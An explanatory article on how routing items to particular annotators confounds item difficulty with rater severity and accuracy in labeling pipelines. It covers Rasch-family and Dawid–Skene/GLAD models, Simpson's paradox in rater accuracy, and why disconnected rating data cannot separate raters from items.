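# Confounding between item difficulty and annotator identity in routed labeling pipelines

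## How routing ties raters to kinds of items

Most machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have labeled, such as photographs tagged with their contents, scans marked normal or abnormal, and pairs of chatbot answers with a note of which is better. An item is a single thing to be labeled. A rater, also called an annotator, reader, judge or worker, is the person or model that labels it. Routing is any rule, automatic or human, that decides which rater gets which item.

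Some projects assign items to raters at random, but many send hard scans to senior radiologists, legal questions to lawyers and disputed cases to a supervisor. The labels then reflect both what the items are like and how those particular people judge. Because these two influences vary together, the data can't show how much each contributed, a problem statisticians call confounding. Suppose one supervisor labels every disputed comment on a website and calls 60% of them offensive. Disputed comments may be mostly offensive, or the supervisor may take offense easily. It is impossible to tell which from the supervisor's labels alone, even with another thousand collected the same way.

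### What items and raters differ in

An item's location is its true position on the scale, such as its quality or degree of abnormality. Its labeling difficulty is how likely raters are to mislabel it or disagree about it. A blank exam script has an extreme location and no difficulty, since every examiner gives it the lowest mark. An essay close to the pass mark has a middling location, and examiners will disagree about it.

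Item difficulty is harder to define and measure than annotator identity. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the label, from impossibility, where the item lacks the necessary information. A specialist may be able to label an ambiguous item, but not one that depends on a missing scan. Difficulty also varies by annotator. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) points out that a task easy for a worker with strong language skills may be hard for one who is better at arithmetic. Because difficulty cannot be measured directly, Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, scored tweets by adding up annotator agreement, the certainty of a predictive model and the median time annotators took. Software trained on the easy tweets did up to 6% better, which suggests that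 easy items get more reliable labels. But agreement and time depend on the annotators, so a tweet that happened to go to annotators who were slow or often disagreed would count as difficult.

Among raters, severity is a constant tendency to rate lower than others would rate the same items. Accuracy is how often, or how consistently, a rater's labels match the truth. An examiner who marks every essay one point too low is severe, but she still ranks the essays correctly, and adding one point to each mark corrects them. If another examiner marks one essay two points too high and the next two points too low, he may not be severe at all, but adding a constant can't correct his marks. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) estimates the two kinds of property separately. It finds one rater overly lenient and another severe, and reports a separate figure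 for each rater's discrimination, which is how sharply the ratings distinguish better work from worse.

The scoring algorithm for Community Notes, the program in which users of X attach context to posts and rate each other's notes, makes a similar split. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes a term for each rater's leniency and a term for each note's helpfulness, which is the note's location. However, *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that as claims got harder to check, raters more often faulted the notes for missing key points, while complaints about accuracy, sources and bias stayed flat. The effect is small, but a note may get a lower helpfulness score because the claim it addresses is hard to check.

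Routing confounds item quality with rater severity, and item difficulty with rater accuracy. A rater who receives mostly poor items looks severe, and one who receives mostly hard items looks inaccurate.

### Why pipelines route

Expert time is expensive, and much of it would be wasted on easy items. In *How Many Workers to Ask?*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) measured how much worker quality matters on easy and hard questions. They used 250,000 answers from 3,000 workers to 2,700 questions on an in-house Microsoft platform, and took the majority answer as correct. They sorted the workers and the questions into nine groups each by error rate. The worst workers erred only 4 percentage points more often than the best on the easiest group of questions, but 50 points more often on the hardest. A manager who sees these figures will save the best workers for the hard questions, which is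 the right choice at least for label quality.

### Routing by topic

Topic rules assign chemistry items to chemists and Korean items to Korean speakers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes about 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers that NVIDIA collected this way, with science items going to people with relevant degrees and code items to people with software engineering experience. One vendor, Translated, managed the annotators for the multilingual items, and another, Scale AI, managed the rest. The multilingual ratings peaked near "equal", while the others peaked near a clear preference for one answer or the other.

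Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give strong verdicts. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality. The ratings cannot show which explanation is right, because no category of prompt went to both vendors. Routing by topic ties subject matter to a particular pool of raters, and so to everything specific to that pool, including its recruiter, training and habits.

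### Routing by predicted difficulty

A pipeline that routes items by difficulty must estimate each item's difficulty before the right annotator has seen it. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) describes an early router of this kind. Annotators read abstracts of randomized medical trials and highlighted the phrases describing participants, interventions and outcomes, so that software could learn to extract them. Crowd workers labeled 4,741 abstracts for training. Another 191 abstracts, used for testing, had labels from both crowd workers and medical experts.

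Yang and colleagues scored a sentence's difficulty by how poorly the crowd's highlighting matched the experts'. The training abstracts had no expert labels, so they trained a tagging program on nine tenths of the crowd data and used its output in place of expert labels for the remaining tenth. They then trained a neural network to predict the score from the sentence's words, and its best predictions correlated with the scores at 0.55 to 0.62. Difficult sentences tended to have complicated structure and a lot of jargon. The score depends on this crowd's mistakes as well as on the sentence, and in the training data it also reflects the tagging program's mistakes, which Yang and colleagues noticed and left in.

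To test routing, they paid $3,000 for experts to redo the intervention labels in the 1,000 abstracts with the most difficult sentences and in 1,000 random ones. About 250 abstracts were in both groups. They then trained the extraction software on different mixtures. Precision is the share of highlighted text that is relevant, recall is the share of relevant text that the software highlights, and F1 combines the two.

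| Who labeled the training abstracts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd only | 81.99 | 54.19 | 65.25 |
| Experts on the random 1,000, crowd on the rest | 85.10 | 57.08 | 68.34 |
| Experts on the difficult 1,000, crowd on the rest | 83.55 | 60.73 | 70.33 |
| Experts on both groups, crowd on the rest | 82.19 | 61.88 | 70.60 |

Difficulty routing beats crowd-only training by five points. About three of those points come from using experts at all, and about two from sending them the difficult abstracts. Most of the gain is in recall. Lay workers rarely highlighted the wrong thing, but they often missed phrases they did not recognize.

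That may explain why the difficulty score correlated only weakly with agreement among raters, at 0.34, 0.30 and 0.31 for the three kinds of phrase. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. If none of the workers recognize a drug name, they will all skip it and so agree perfectly, and a router that flags sentences only when workers disagree will not flag the sentence.

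The experiment also had both experts and crowd workers label both the difficult and the random abstracts. Software trained on the difficult abstracts alone scored 66.72 with expert labels and 58.45 with crowd labels, a gap of 8.3 points. On the random abstracts the gap was 6.5. A router in production would not collect the data needed to measure these gaps, because it would send difficult abstracts only to experts and the others only to the crowd. The closest comparison in the experiment, between experts on difficult abstracts and the crowd on random ones, gives a gap of 6.2 points, which understates how much experts add on difficult abstracts.

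### Routing by model uncertainty

When a language model does the first labeling, its uncertainty can determine which items reach a human. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each item an uncertainty score and sets two thresholds. A fast model labels items below the lower threshold, a slower reasoning model labels those between the two, and a person labels those above the upper one. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the method cut annotation cost by 78.51% compared with using only humans and kept the error rate under 5%. Its error guarantee assumes that the human label is correct.

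The retailer Wayfair uses a related scheme to decide whether a picture can serve as a product's main image. The router in *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that each of two versions of a language model will be right and sends people the images on which both will probably fail. It sent them 21.7% of the 1,405 test images, and accuracy reached 82.8%, against 68.0% for the cheaper model alone. Part of the rise occurs because Lyu and colleagues count every image that a human reviewed as correct. Without the human step, the router scored 69.5%. Sending people a random 21.7% of the images would have raised that to about 76% by the same counting, so the remaining seven points or so come from how the router chose the images.

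This rule ties human raters to the images that the models handle poorly. Lyu and colleagues state that the human labels concentrate on ambiguous images and on those where the models disagree or look unreliable, so these labels are not a random sample. How often the reviewers err on such images is unknown, because their labels are also the reference for measuring errors.

### Routing by disagreement

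In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of comments on Bangladesh's July uprising, two annotators labeled each comment, a senior validator settled their disagreements, and a small panel handled the difficult cases. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark for reading implied meaning, had one trained annotator review the 47 of 300 scenarios that its checks had flagged. The same practice appears in medicine, where *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) relies on a single senior haematologist.

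Such an adjudicator sees almost nothing but contested items, so an analyst can't distinguish the adjudicator's personal leaning from a feature of those items. The adjudicator also never sees the items on which the first raters made the same mistake. The Bangladesh study at least keeps both initial labels, the annotators' confidence and the validator's decision, so a later analyst can see who gave which label. Many projects publish far less. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from language-processing papers and found that 90.4% reported how annotators were recruited, but only 18.7% reported any training. Papers often didn't mention adjudication either, so a reader may have no way to tell that any routing took place.

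Routing algorithms can also use the answers already collected to set how many more raters an item gets. *Accurate inference of crowdsourcing properties when using efficient allocation strategies* (2019) simulated one such algorithm on 1,000 tasks. Easy tasks were heavily overrepresented among those it finished, and hard tasks heavily underrepresented, because it moved workers away from tasks that looked too hard to settle.

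### Raters who choose their own items

On commercial crowdsourcing platforms, workers browse the available tasks and start any they qualify for, roughly first come, first served (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021, *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*). *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) measured the correlation between how many questions workers answered and how often they were right in four public datasets. It was about −0.38 in two datasets and close to zero in the other two. The negative correlations were partly due to spammers, who answered many yes-or-no questions with about 50% accuracy. Workers who answer more questions cast more votes, so their errors have more influence on the combined labels.

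Volunteers have other motives for choosing items. *Private Blotto* (2023) cites work on how partisan affiliation affects which tweets people choose to fact-check. Self-selection can therefore link raters' taste, effort and politics to the items they label. It is also the hardest of these routing rules to model afterwards because nobody wrote it down, whereas an analyst can look up a difficulty router's score and threshold.

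### A better rater with a lower score

Routing can make an expert look less accurate than a novice even when the correct answers are known. For example, an expert might be right on 95% of easy items and 80% of hard ones, and a novice on 85% and 60%. If the pipeline gives the expert only hard items and the novice 90% easy ones, the expert's overall accuracy will be about 80% and the novice's about 82.5%.

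| Rater | Right on easy items | Right on hard items | Easy share of load | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 95% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Novice | 85% | 60% | 90% | 82.5% |

The novice's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 60 = 82.5%. The expert is better by 10 points on easy items and 20 on hard ones, but has lower overall accuracy. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. With these accuracies, it occurs when easy items make up more than 80% of the novice's load. If both raters had received half easy and half hard items, the expert would have scored 87.5% and the novice 72.5%.

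Many pipelines weight votes by observed accuracy, which here would give the novice's vote more weight. Suppose both raters label a hard yes-or-no item and their errors are independent. The expert is right and the novice wrong 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4), and the reverse happens 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6). So when they disagree on hard items, the expert is right about 73% of the time, but the novice's answer always wins the weighted vote.

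Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that a single accuracy score is often not enough when questions vary in difficulty. Scoring easy and hard items separately would rank the raters correctly on the hard ones, if somebody knows which items are hard and the novice has labeled enough of them. But this pipeline's data would still contain no evidence of the expert's 95% accuracy on easy items, because the expert never labeled any.

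## Models that separate raters from items

The expert's 80% and the novice's 82.5% are misleading because each figure depends on both the rater and the batch of items. Exam boards have long had the same problem when comparing pupils who sat different papers. Their main solution is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models in which each item and each respondent has its own number, and each response depends on both numbers.

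### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960. For a test with right and wrong answers, it is a subtraction:

log-odds of a right answer = person's ability − question's difficulty

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The model measures everything in logits, which are the natural logarithm of the odds. When a pupil's ability equals a question's difficulty, the difference is 0 logits and the pupil has a 50% chance of answering correctly. That chance rises to 73% when ability is one logit above difficulty, and to 88% when it is two logits above.

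The same subtraction works for labels. The log-odds that an examiner passes an essay equal the essay's location minus the examiner's severity. Suppose examiners A and B both mark the same 100 essays.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 40 | 24 |
| A fails | 8 | 28 |

The 68 essays on which A and B agree carry no information about which rater is more severe. Of the other 32, A passed and B failed 24, and the reverse happened on 8. In the model, the odds of "A passes, B fails" against the reverse on any single essay depend only on the gap between the two severities, because the essay's location counts equally in both outcomes and cancels. The estimated gap is therefore ln(24 ÷ 8), or 1.10 logits. Better or worse essays would have given the same estimate, apart from chance.

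Suppose B alone checks another essay against ten equally demanding yes-or-no criteria and finds that it meets four. B's odds are 4 to 6. A is more lenient by 1.10 logits, which triples the odds, so A's odds would have been 12 to 6, or about 6.7 criteria out of ten. The essay's adjusted score is about 5.4, the number an examiner halfway between A and B would have found. This adjustment is only possible because A and B both marked the same 100 essays earlier.

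### The many-facet Rasch model

Most rating schemes have several criteria and more than two grades. The many-facet Rasch model (MFRM), which Linacre set out in 1989, handles both by looking at neighboring grades, such as 4 and 3:

log(chance of grade k ÷ chance of grade k − 1) = item location − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold for grade k

The item's location is how good the essay is. Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to earn high marks on one criterion, such as grammar, not how hard the essay is to mark. The threshold is the added difficulty of moving up from one grade to the next. Adding one logit to every rater's severity and subtracting one from every criterion's difficulty would leave the formula's result unchanged, so analysts fix the average severity at zero. Severity is therefore relative to the rest of the panel, and the estimates can't show whether the panel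 as a whole is harsh.

In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes works through a real case from the writing section of TestDaF, an exam in German as a foreign language. Eighteen raters placed essays at level 5, 4, 3 or below 3 on each of three criteria, with two raters marking each essay. Examinee 111 had an estimated proficiency of 5.38 logits. Subtracting the difficulty of the language criterion (0.53) and the severity of Rater 13 (2.09) leaves 2.76. The threshold for level 5 is 3.70, so the log-odds of level 5 over level 4 are 2.76 − 3.70 = −0.94, or odds of about 0.39 to 1. Repeating the calculation for the other thresholds and scaling the results to add up to 100% gives a 27% chance of level 5, 69% of level 4 and 4% of level 3. With a rater of average severity, the chance of level 5 would have been 76%.

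Rater 13 gave the examinee a 4. The other rater, Rater 16, was the only one on the panel more severe than Rater 13. Their marks averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but the model's adjusted score was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. Over the whole exam, the adjustment would have moved 17.3% of examinees by one level, 41 down and 12 up.

Average marks alone are not enough to compare how strict raters are. Raters 14 and 10 had nearly the same average, 3.45 and 3.48, but the model estimated their severities at 1.83 and −1.02, nearly three logits apart. Rater 14 marked harshly but had received good essays, while Rater 10 marked leniently but had received weaker ones.

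Agreement between raters can be misleading as well. Raters 13 and 16 gave the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they shared, one of the best rates on the panel, but they agreed because both were harsh. Raters 13 and 03 agreed on only 5 of 21, and Rater 03 gave the higher level on the other 16. These two ranked the essays in a fairly similar order, so most of their disagreement was a difference in severity, which is easy to correct. All these raters had extensive training, yet their severities still spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the range between the best and worst examinees.

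### Raters who differ in more than severity

The basic MFRM uses one set of thresholds for all raters. But some raters avoid the ends of the scale, a habit called centrality. They are too lenient on bad work and too harsh on good work, so a single severity can't describe them. Giving each rater separate thresholds lets the model represent this habit. For example, if an item is exactly in the middle of a three-grade scale, a rater with thresholds at −1 and +1 logits gives it the middle grade 58% of the time, while an equally severe rater with thresholds at −3 and +3 does so 91% of the time.

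These thresholds need more data. The Council of Europe chapter cites a rule of thumb of at least ten ratings per grade, which now applies to each rater separately. An adjudicator who sees only borderline cases may rarely use the top and bottom grades.

Separate thresholds still can't describe an erratic rater. In *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, Uto and Ueno multiply the whole right-hand side of the formula by the rater's consistency and the task's discrimination. If an essay is one logit above the threshold between two grades, a rater with a consistency of 2 prefers the higher grade 88% of the time, while a rater with a consistency of 0.5 prefers it only 62% of the time.

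Uto and Ueno simulated ten raters marking 30 examinees on five tasks, then replaced half the marks of some raters with random ones. With six erratic raters out of ten, the typical error in an examinee's estimated ability was 0.26 standard deviations if the model treated all raters as equally consistent, and 0.18 if it let consistency vary by rater. Raters who overused two grades did much less harm. The error was 0.158 with thresholds common to all raters and 0.152 with separate thresholds for each. In a test with real essays, Uto and Ueno told some students to mark strictly or leniently, and the estimated severities matched the instructions. They also told three students to spend at most 15 seconds on each essay, expecting erratic marks, but the estimated consistency of these three was not low.

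All of these models still assume that a rater's severity stays the same for the whole job. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes that assumption in two stages. First, a rater's severity can vary from item to item around an average, and the model estimates the amount of variation for each rater. Second, severity can depend on the item rated just before, so an average essay may get a lower rating after a brilliant one. The raters' ability to tell good items from bad ones can also change during the session.

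The model was tested on ratings from 100 people, who each smelled ten of 58 odors and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible they were. Letting severity vary by odor, together with some other additions, lowered WAIC, a measure of predictive error, by about 1,500. Adding order effects lowered it by only 14 more. The large improvement is unsurprising, since people like different smells. Evidence that one odor affected the rating of the next is weak, because the uncertainty range included zero even for the raters with the largest estimated effects. Evidence of a practice effect is stronger, with discrimination rising by about 28% between the first odor and the eighth or ninth.

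If order effects turn out to be common in labeling, routing will influence rater severity. A senior reviewer who receives one poor item after another would judge each against other poor items, and might rate the same item more harshly or more leniently in a mixed queue.

### Hate speech and the identity of annotators

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is a large application of the MFRM to machine-learning labels. Kennedy and colleagues had 10,000 annotators rate 50,000 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter. They asked ten questions about each comment, on topics including respect, insult, dehumanization, violence and genocide, rather than only whether it was hate speech. The comment is the item, and its location is how hateful it is. Each question is a criterion. The genocide question has a high difficulty because only extreme comments get high ratings on it. A severe annotator tends to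 rate comments as less hateful than other annotators do. The model gives each comment a hatefulness score that adjusts for the severity of the annotators who rated it. Other researchers have applied the MFRM to ratings of AI-written summaries and to AI judges.

But one severity per annotator may not be enough if people react differently to hatred of different groups. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tested this in three ways. They first fitted the model separately to 19,686 annotations of comments about Black people and 7,333 annotations of comments about white people, holding the difficulty of the questions constant. This gave two severities for each of the 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds of comment. The median Black annotator was 0.35 logits less severe on comments about Black people than on comments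 about white people, which multiplies the odds of a higher hate rating by 1.42 and would raise a 50% chance to 59%. The median white annotator showed almost no difference, at −0.03 logits.

Race had the largest effect. Liberals were also more sensitive than conservatives to comments about Black people relative to comments about white people. The same was true of non-religious annotators compared with Christians, women compared with men, and queer annotators compared with straight ones. Income and education made no significant difference.

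Sachdeva and colleagues then fitted a single model with a rater-by-type interaction, an extra term for each combination of annotator and target group. Its results correlated with the earlier ones at 0.77. Most of the individual terms were indistinguishable from zero, as expected when these annotators had rated, on average, at most about six relevant comments.

The third test pooled annotators by race, using 55,603 annotations of comments about eight racial categories. In most categories, annotators gave higher hate ratings to comments about their own group. The effect was statistically significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators, but not for Latinx annotators, despite plenty of data on them. The pooled result is more trustworthy than an estimate of any one annotator's bias, and it supports adjusting for groups more than flagging individuals.

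Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because nobody has a correct hatefulness score to compare the ratings with. The model measures the difference between two groups of annotators but can't be used to determine which group is right. The annotators also decided which group each comment was about. They agreed only moderately on this, and their own identities may have influenced their decisions.

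These findings matter when a company routes comments by topic. If it sends comments about Black people mainly to Black annotators, a model with one severity per person will count part of their extra sensitivity as hatefulness in the comments. Sachdeva and colleagues advise against using people's sensitivity as a reason to assign them comments about their own group. They would rather train annotators from the majority to notice what those people notice.

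### Models of accuracy

Models in the Rasch family don't represent whether a label is correct. An analyst can use them to show that one radiologist reports more tumors than another, but not which of them is mistaken. A second family of models assumes that every item has a true category, which the analyst can't see.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed their model for patient records, where entries can be wrong and the true answer is unavailable. The model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater uses each label for each true category. Suppose half of all scans contain a tumor. Rater A labels 90% of tumors and 60% of healthy scans correctly, while Rater B labels 60% of tumors and 95% of healthy scans correctly. If A reports a tumor and B doesn't, the chance of a tumor is 0.9 × 0.4 ÷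 (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95), or 49%. If B reports one and A doesn't, it is 67%, because B rarely raises false alarms and so B's "yes" is stronger evidence. A single accuracy score for each rater, 75% for A and 77.5% for B, would not show how their errors differ.

A computer can estimate the matrices from the votes alone. It can start from the majority vote on each item, tally each rater's errors against it, use the tallies to reweight the votes, and repeat until the results settle. According to the documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistics, the model is fairly easy to extend to data in which not every rater rates every item.

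Routed pipelines produce data of that kind, but the model assumes that all items in the same true category are equally hard, including faint and obvious tumors. If the pipeline sends the faint tumors to the expert, the expert's matrix looks worse, just as the expert's overall accuracy did.

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced a model with a difficulty for each item. They called it GLAD, for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties". It uses a product:

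log-odds of a correct label = rater's ability × item's easiness

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 62% of the time when the easiness is 0.25. For a rater with an ability of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 53%. As easiness falls to zero, every rater's accuracy approaches 50%, so the hardest items are useless for telling good raters from bad. A rater with zero ability is guessing. According to *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022), a negative ability implies that the rater has misunderstood the task.

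GLAD estimates item difficulty, but it describes each rater with a single ability parameter, where Dawid and Skene use a matrix, so it can't represent someone who catches every tumor but raises many false alarms. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out two oddities of the version for more than two categories. That version treats all wrong labels as equally likely, which is typically unrealistic, and it assumes raters are right half the time on the hardest items, even when there are ten labels and a random guess would be right one time in ten.

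*Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) combines the two approaches for yes-or-no labels. Each rater has one accuracy for items whose true answer is yes and another for items whose true answer is no. Each item has a difficulty, which the model subtracts from the rater's accuracy, as Rasch did. Each item also has a discrimination, which multiplies the result, and a guessing rate, which is the minimum chance that any rater labels it correctly. Setting all difficulties and guessing rates to zero and all discriminations to one gives Dawid and Skene's model.

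Models that subtract difficulty and models that multiply by easiness can make quite different predictions. Suppose an expert's accuracy drops from 95% on easy items to 80% on hard ones, or from 2.94 to 1.39 in logits. A novice who is right on 85% of the easy items would be right on 54% of the hard ones under the subtractive model and 69% under the multiplicative one. An analyst who has no hard-item labels from the novice has to assume that one of these predictions is right.

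Han and colleagues compared seven versions on two datasets. In one, five dentists looked for tooth decay in roughly 4,000 X-rays. In the other, nearly 200 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk each judged some of about 3,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one implied the other. The version with difficulty and discrimination but no guessing predicted best on both. Dawid and Skene's model fitted the dental data poorly. It predicted too many X-rays on which the dentists would split almost evenly, as expected from a model that treats all cases as equally difficult. Modeling difficulty was not enough on its own, since versions that gave each rater a single accuracy did much worse on the dental data than those with two. None of the seven reproduced the overall pattern of the Mechanical Turk ratings well, perhaps because many of those workers gave few or careless answers.

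### Two kinds of difficulty

The word "difficulty" appears in nearly all these models, but it does not always mean the same thing.

| Model | What it estimates for each rater | What it estimates for each item |
|---|---|---|
| MFRM | Severity | Location |
| Generalized MFRM | Severity, thresholds, consistency | Location |
| Dawid–Skene | Confusion matrix | True category |
| GLAD | Ability | True category, labeling difficulty |
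| Hierarchical Bayesian model | Accuracy on each true category | True category, labeling difficulty, discrimination, guessing rate |

The MFRM captures labeling difficulty only to the extent that it results from an item's location on the scale. Two equally severe examiners will disagree half the time about an essay on the pass mark, but only 9% of the time about one three logits above it. If two comments are equally hateful but one is ambiguous, the model still predicts the same amount of disagreement about both. GLAD and the hierarchical model can assign those two comments different difficulties, but they have no scale within a category, so a mildly offensive comment and a vicious one both count simply as offensive.

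An analyst therefore needs the MFRM or one of its extensions if a rater may have received poor items, and GLAD or the hierarchical model if a rater may have received hard ones. Both are concerns when a pipeline sends difficult, low-quality answers to senior reviewers.

### When the data do not fit

Real ratings never match a model exactly, and psychometricians disagree about what to do when the mismatch is large. Followers of Rasch blame the data, because they see the model as a statement of what measurement requires. They hold that the comparison between two essays must not depend on who marked them, just as the comparison between two weights must not depend on the scales. The Council of Europe chapter calls this invariance the most important advantage of Rasch models. Other IRT models lack it. For example, if one rater is twice as consistent as another, the same two essays are twice as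 far apart, in logits, in the first rater's marks. Followers of Rasch therefore think an exam board that finds misfit should rewrite the criteria, or retrain or replace the raters, rather than change the model.

Most other users of IRT think a model should describe the data and be changed if it doesn't fit. Uto and Ueno added rater consistency to their model because real raters differ in it. Han and colleagues tried several versions and preferred the one that predicted best.

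In practice the two camps differ less than this suggests. The Council of Europe chapter accepts that any model will fail given enough data, and judges a model by whether it fits well enough to be useful. For each rater it reports infit, which compares the rater's unexpected marks with the number the model allows for. The ideal is 1, and a common rule accepts anything from 0.5 to 1.5. All 18 TestDaF raters passed, the worst with 1.39, though that rater would have failed the limit of 1.3 that some researchers prefer.

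The Rasch position makes most sense for an exam board that can retrain its raters before the next sitting. A team that has already bought a million labels can't do that, and discarding every rater who doesn't fit the model would waste many of the labels. More flexible models let the team keep them, but each added parameter takes data to estimate, and the resulting score is harder to interpret.

Routing causes problems for both Rasch and generalized models. The Council of Europe chapter warns that a rater can misfit because the work was unusual, even when the rating was not. A specialist who receives all the strange cases will give many marks that differ from the model's predictions. A strict follower of Rasch might drop the specialist from the panel. A generalized model would keep the specialist but estimate a low consistency, and so give little weight to the one person qualified to judge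 those cases.

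## When the data cannot separate raters from items

The models in the previous section rely on overlap between raters, such as the 100 essays that examiners A and B both marked. Suppose instead that a company checks its chatbot by sending A the answers to easy prompts and B the answers to hard ones, with no answer going to both. If B passes fewer answers than A, the chatbot may do worse on hard prompts, or B may be stricter.

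### Two explanations with the same predictions

In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a pass equal the answer's location minus the rater's severity. The table gives two explanations for the same labels. In the first, both raters have a severity of 0 and B's answers are worse than A's. In the second, B's severity is 1.5 logits and the two sets of answers are equally good.

| Answer | Rater | Location, if B is as severe as A | Location, if B is 1.5 logits more severe | Chance of a pass in both cases |
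|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | A | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | B | 0.5 | 2 | 62% |
| 4 | B | −0.5 | 1 | 38% |

For answer 3, the log-odds are 0.5 − 0 in the first explanation and 2 − 1.5 in the second. Any other constant c would work as well as 1.5, because it cancels:

(location + c) − (severity + c) = location − severity

Fitting the model means finding the values that make the collected labels most probable. Adding c to B's severity and to the locations of all B's answers changes none of the probabilities, so every value of c fits equally well. This remains true however many labels are added from the same assignment. Adding criteria doesn't help either, because c cancels within each criterion.

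The usual convention of fixing the average severity at zero doesn't rule out either explanation. The first already has an average severity of zero. The second meets the convention once A's severity is set to −0.75, B's is set to 0.75, and all four answers are lowered by 0.75.

### The multiplicative version

Models of accuracy have the same weakness. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) points out that GLAD's easiness multiplies the rater's ability instead of shifting it, so the free constant is a multiplier. Suppose specialists label all the hard scans and generalists label all the easy ones. If the specialists have an ability of 1.4 and the hard scans an easiness of 1, the log-odds of a correct label are 1.4 and the specialists are right 80% of the time. Doubling the ability to 2.8 and halving the easiness to 0.5 gives the same log-odds.

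The two versions give different predictions for scans that the specialists never see. On a scan with an easiness of 1, the first version predicts that the specialists would be right 80% of the time, and the second predicts 94%. That is why the accuracy of the expert in the first section, who labeled only hard items, could not be measured on easy ones.

Whitehill and colleagues gave GLAD a prior, an assumption about how the parameters are spread before any labels arrive. They assumed that abilities and the logarithms of easiness each follow a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 1. In connected data, this prior mainly fixes the units. When two panels share no items, it also favors solutions in which the panels are about equally able and their scans about equally easy, even though the router sent them scans of unequal difficulty.

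Accuracy models are also ambiguous because they predict the same labels if every true answer is reversed and every good rater becomes reliably wrong. Han and colleagues remove this possibility by excluding adversarial raters, who do worse than chance. This constraint is sensible for most labeling work, but it will select the wrong set of answers if a separate panel shares a misconception and gets most of its hard items wrong.

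### Connected data

A graph shows whether a dataset has this problem. Each rater and each item is a point, and each label is a line between the rater and the item. The data are connected if a path of lines leads from each rater to every other. Raters A and C need not share an item if each shares one with rater B. If the graph has separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant.

The number of labels matters much less than where they fall. With 500 raters and 500 items on each side of a router, the data would be in two disconnected pieces even if every rater labeled every item on their own side, which is half of all possible labels. If the same 1,000 raters received items at random, a few labels each would probably connect them. According to *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025), a random network of this kind is very likely to be disconnected when the labels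 cover less than about ln(1,000) ÷ 1,000 of the possible rater-item pairs, or roughly seven items per rater.

A plan that looks connected may not stay connected when raters carry it out. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, warns that pairs of raters who are supposed to change partners each session may not do so unless someone supervises them. Software can check connectivity automatically. *Inverse Suitability* (2026) describes a program that estimates riders' skill and the difficulty of the conditions they ride in. If the riders and conditions are not connected, or if there are too few conditions per rider or riders per condition, the program switches off the individual estimates and gives only an average curve for everyone. Labeling software could likewise refuse to adjust for rater severity when its data are disconnected or too sparse.

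Raters can also be linked through shared batches. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent. One reviewer scored recordings from all 14 batches. A stricter reviewer joined in May and took about half of each later batch. The raw scores then flattened, which made it look as though the agent had stopped improving. Within the shared batches, the two reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and after adjustment for this difference, the agent's reliability had risen by 0.53 from March to August. The adjustment is valid only if the split within each batch is independent of difficulty. If the stricter reviewer had received the harder interviews, some of their difficulty would have been counted as the reviewer's severity.

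### Guttman splits

Even with connected data, the gap between two raters can be impossible to estimate. The 1.10-logit gap between examiners A and B in the previous section was ln(24 ÷ 8), where 8 is the number of essays that failed with A and passed with B. If there had been no such essays, the estimated gap would have been infinite. A would clearly be more lenient, but we could not estimate by how much.

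A Guttman split, named after the psychometrician Louis Guttman, is the same problem between two groups. Linacre found one in the judging of an Olympic figure-skating event. All nine judges scored all 80 performances, so the data were as connected as possible. The best five performances received 5.8 or 5.9 from every judge, and none of the other 75 got more than 5.8. No judge scored any of the 75 above any of the five, so the distance between the two groups was unknown. Linacre did not notice the split for ten years, although the fitting program took over 700 passes through the data instead of the usual 20 or so.

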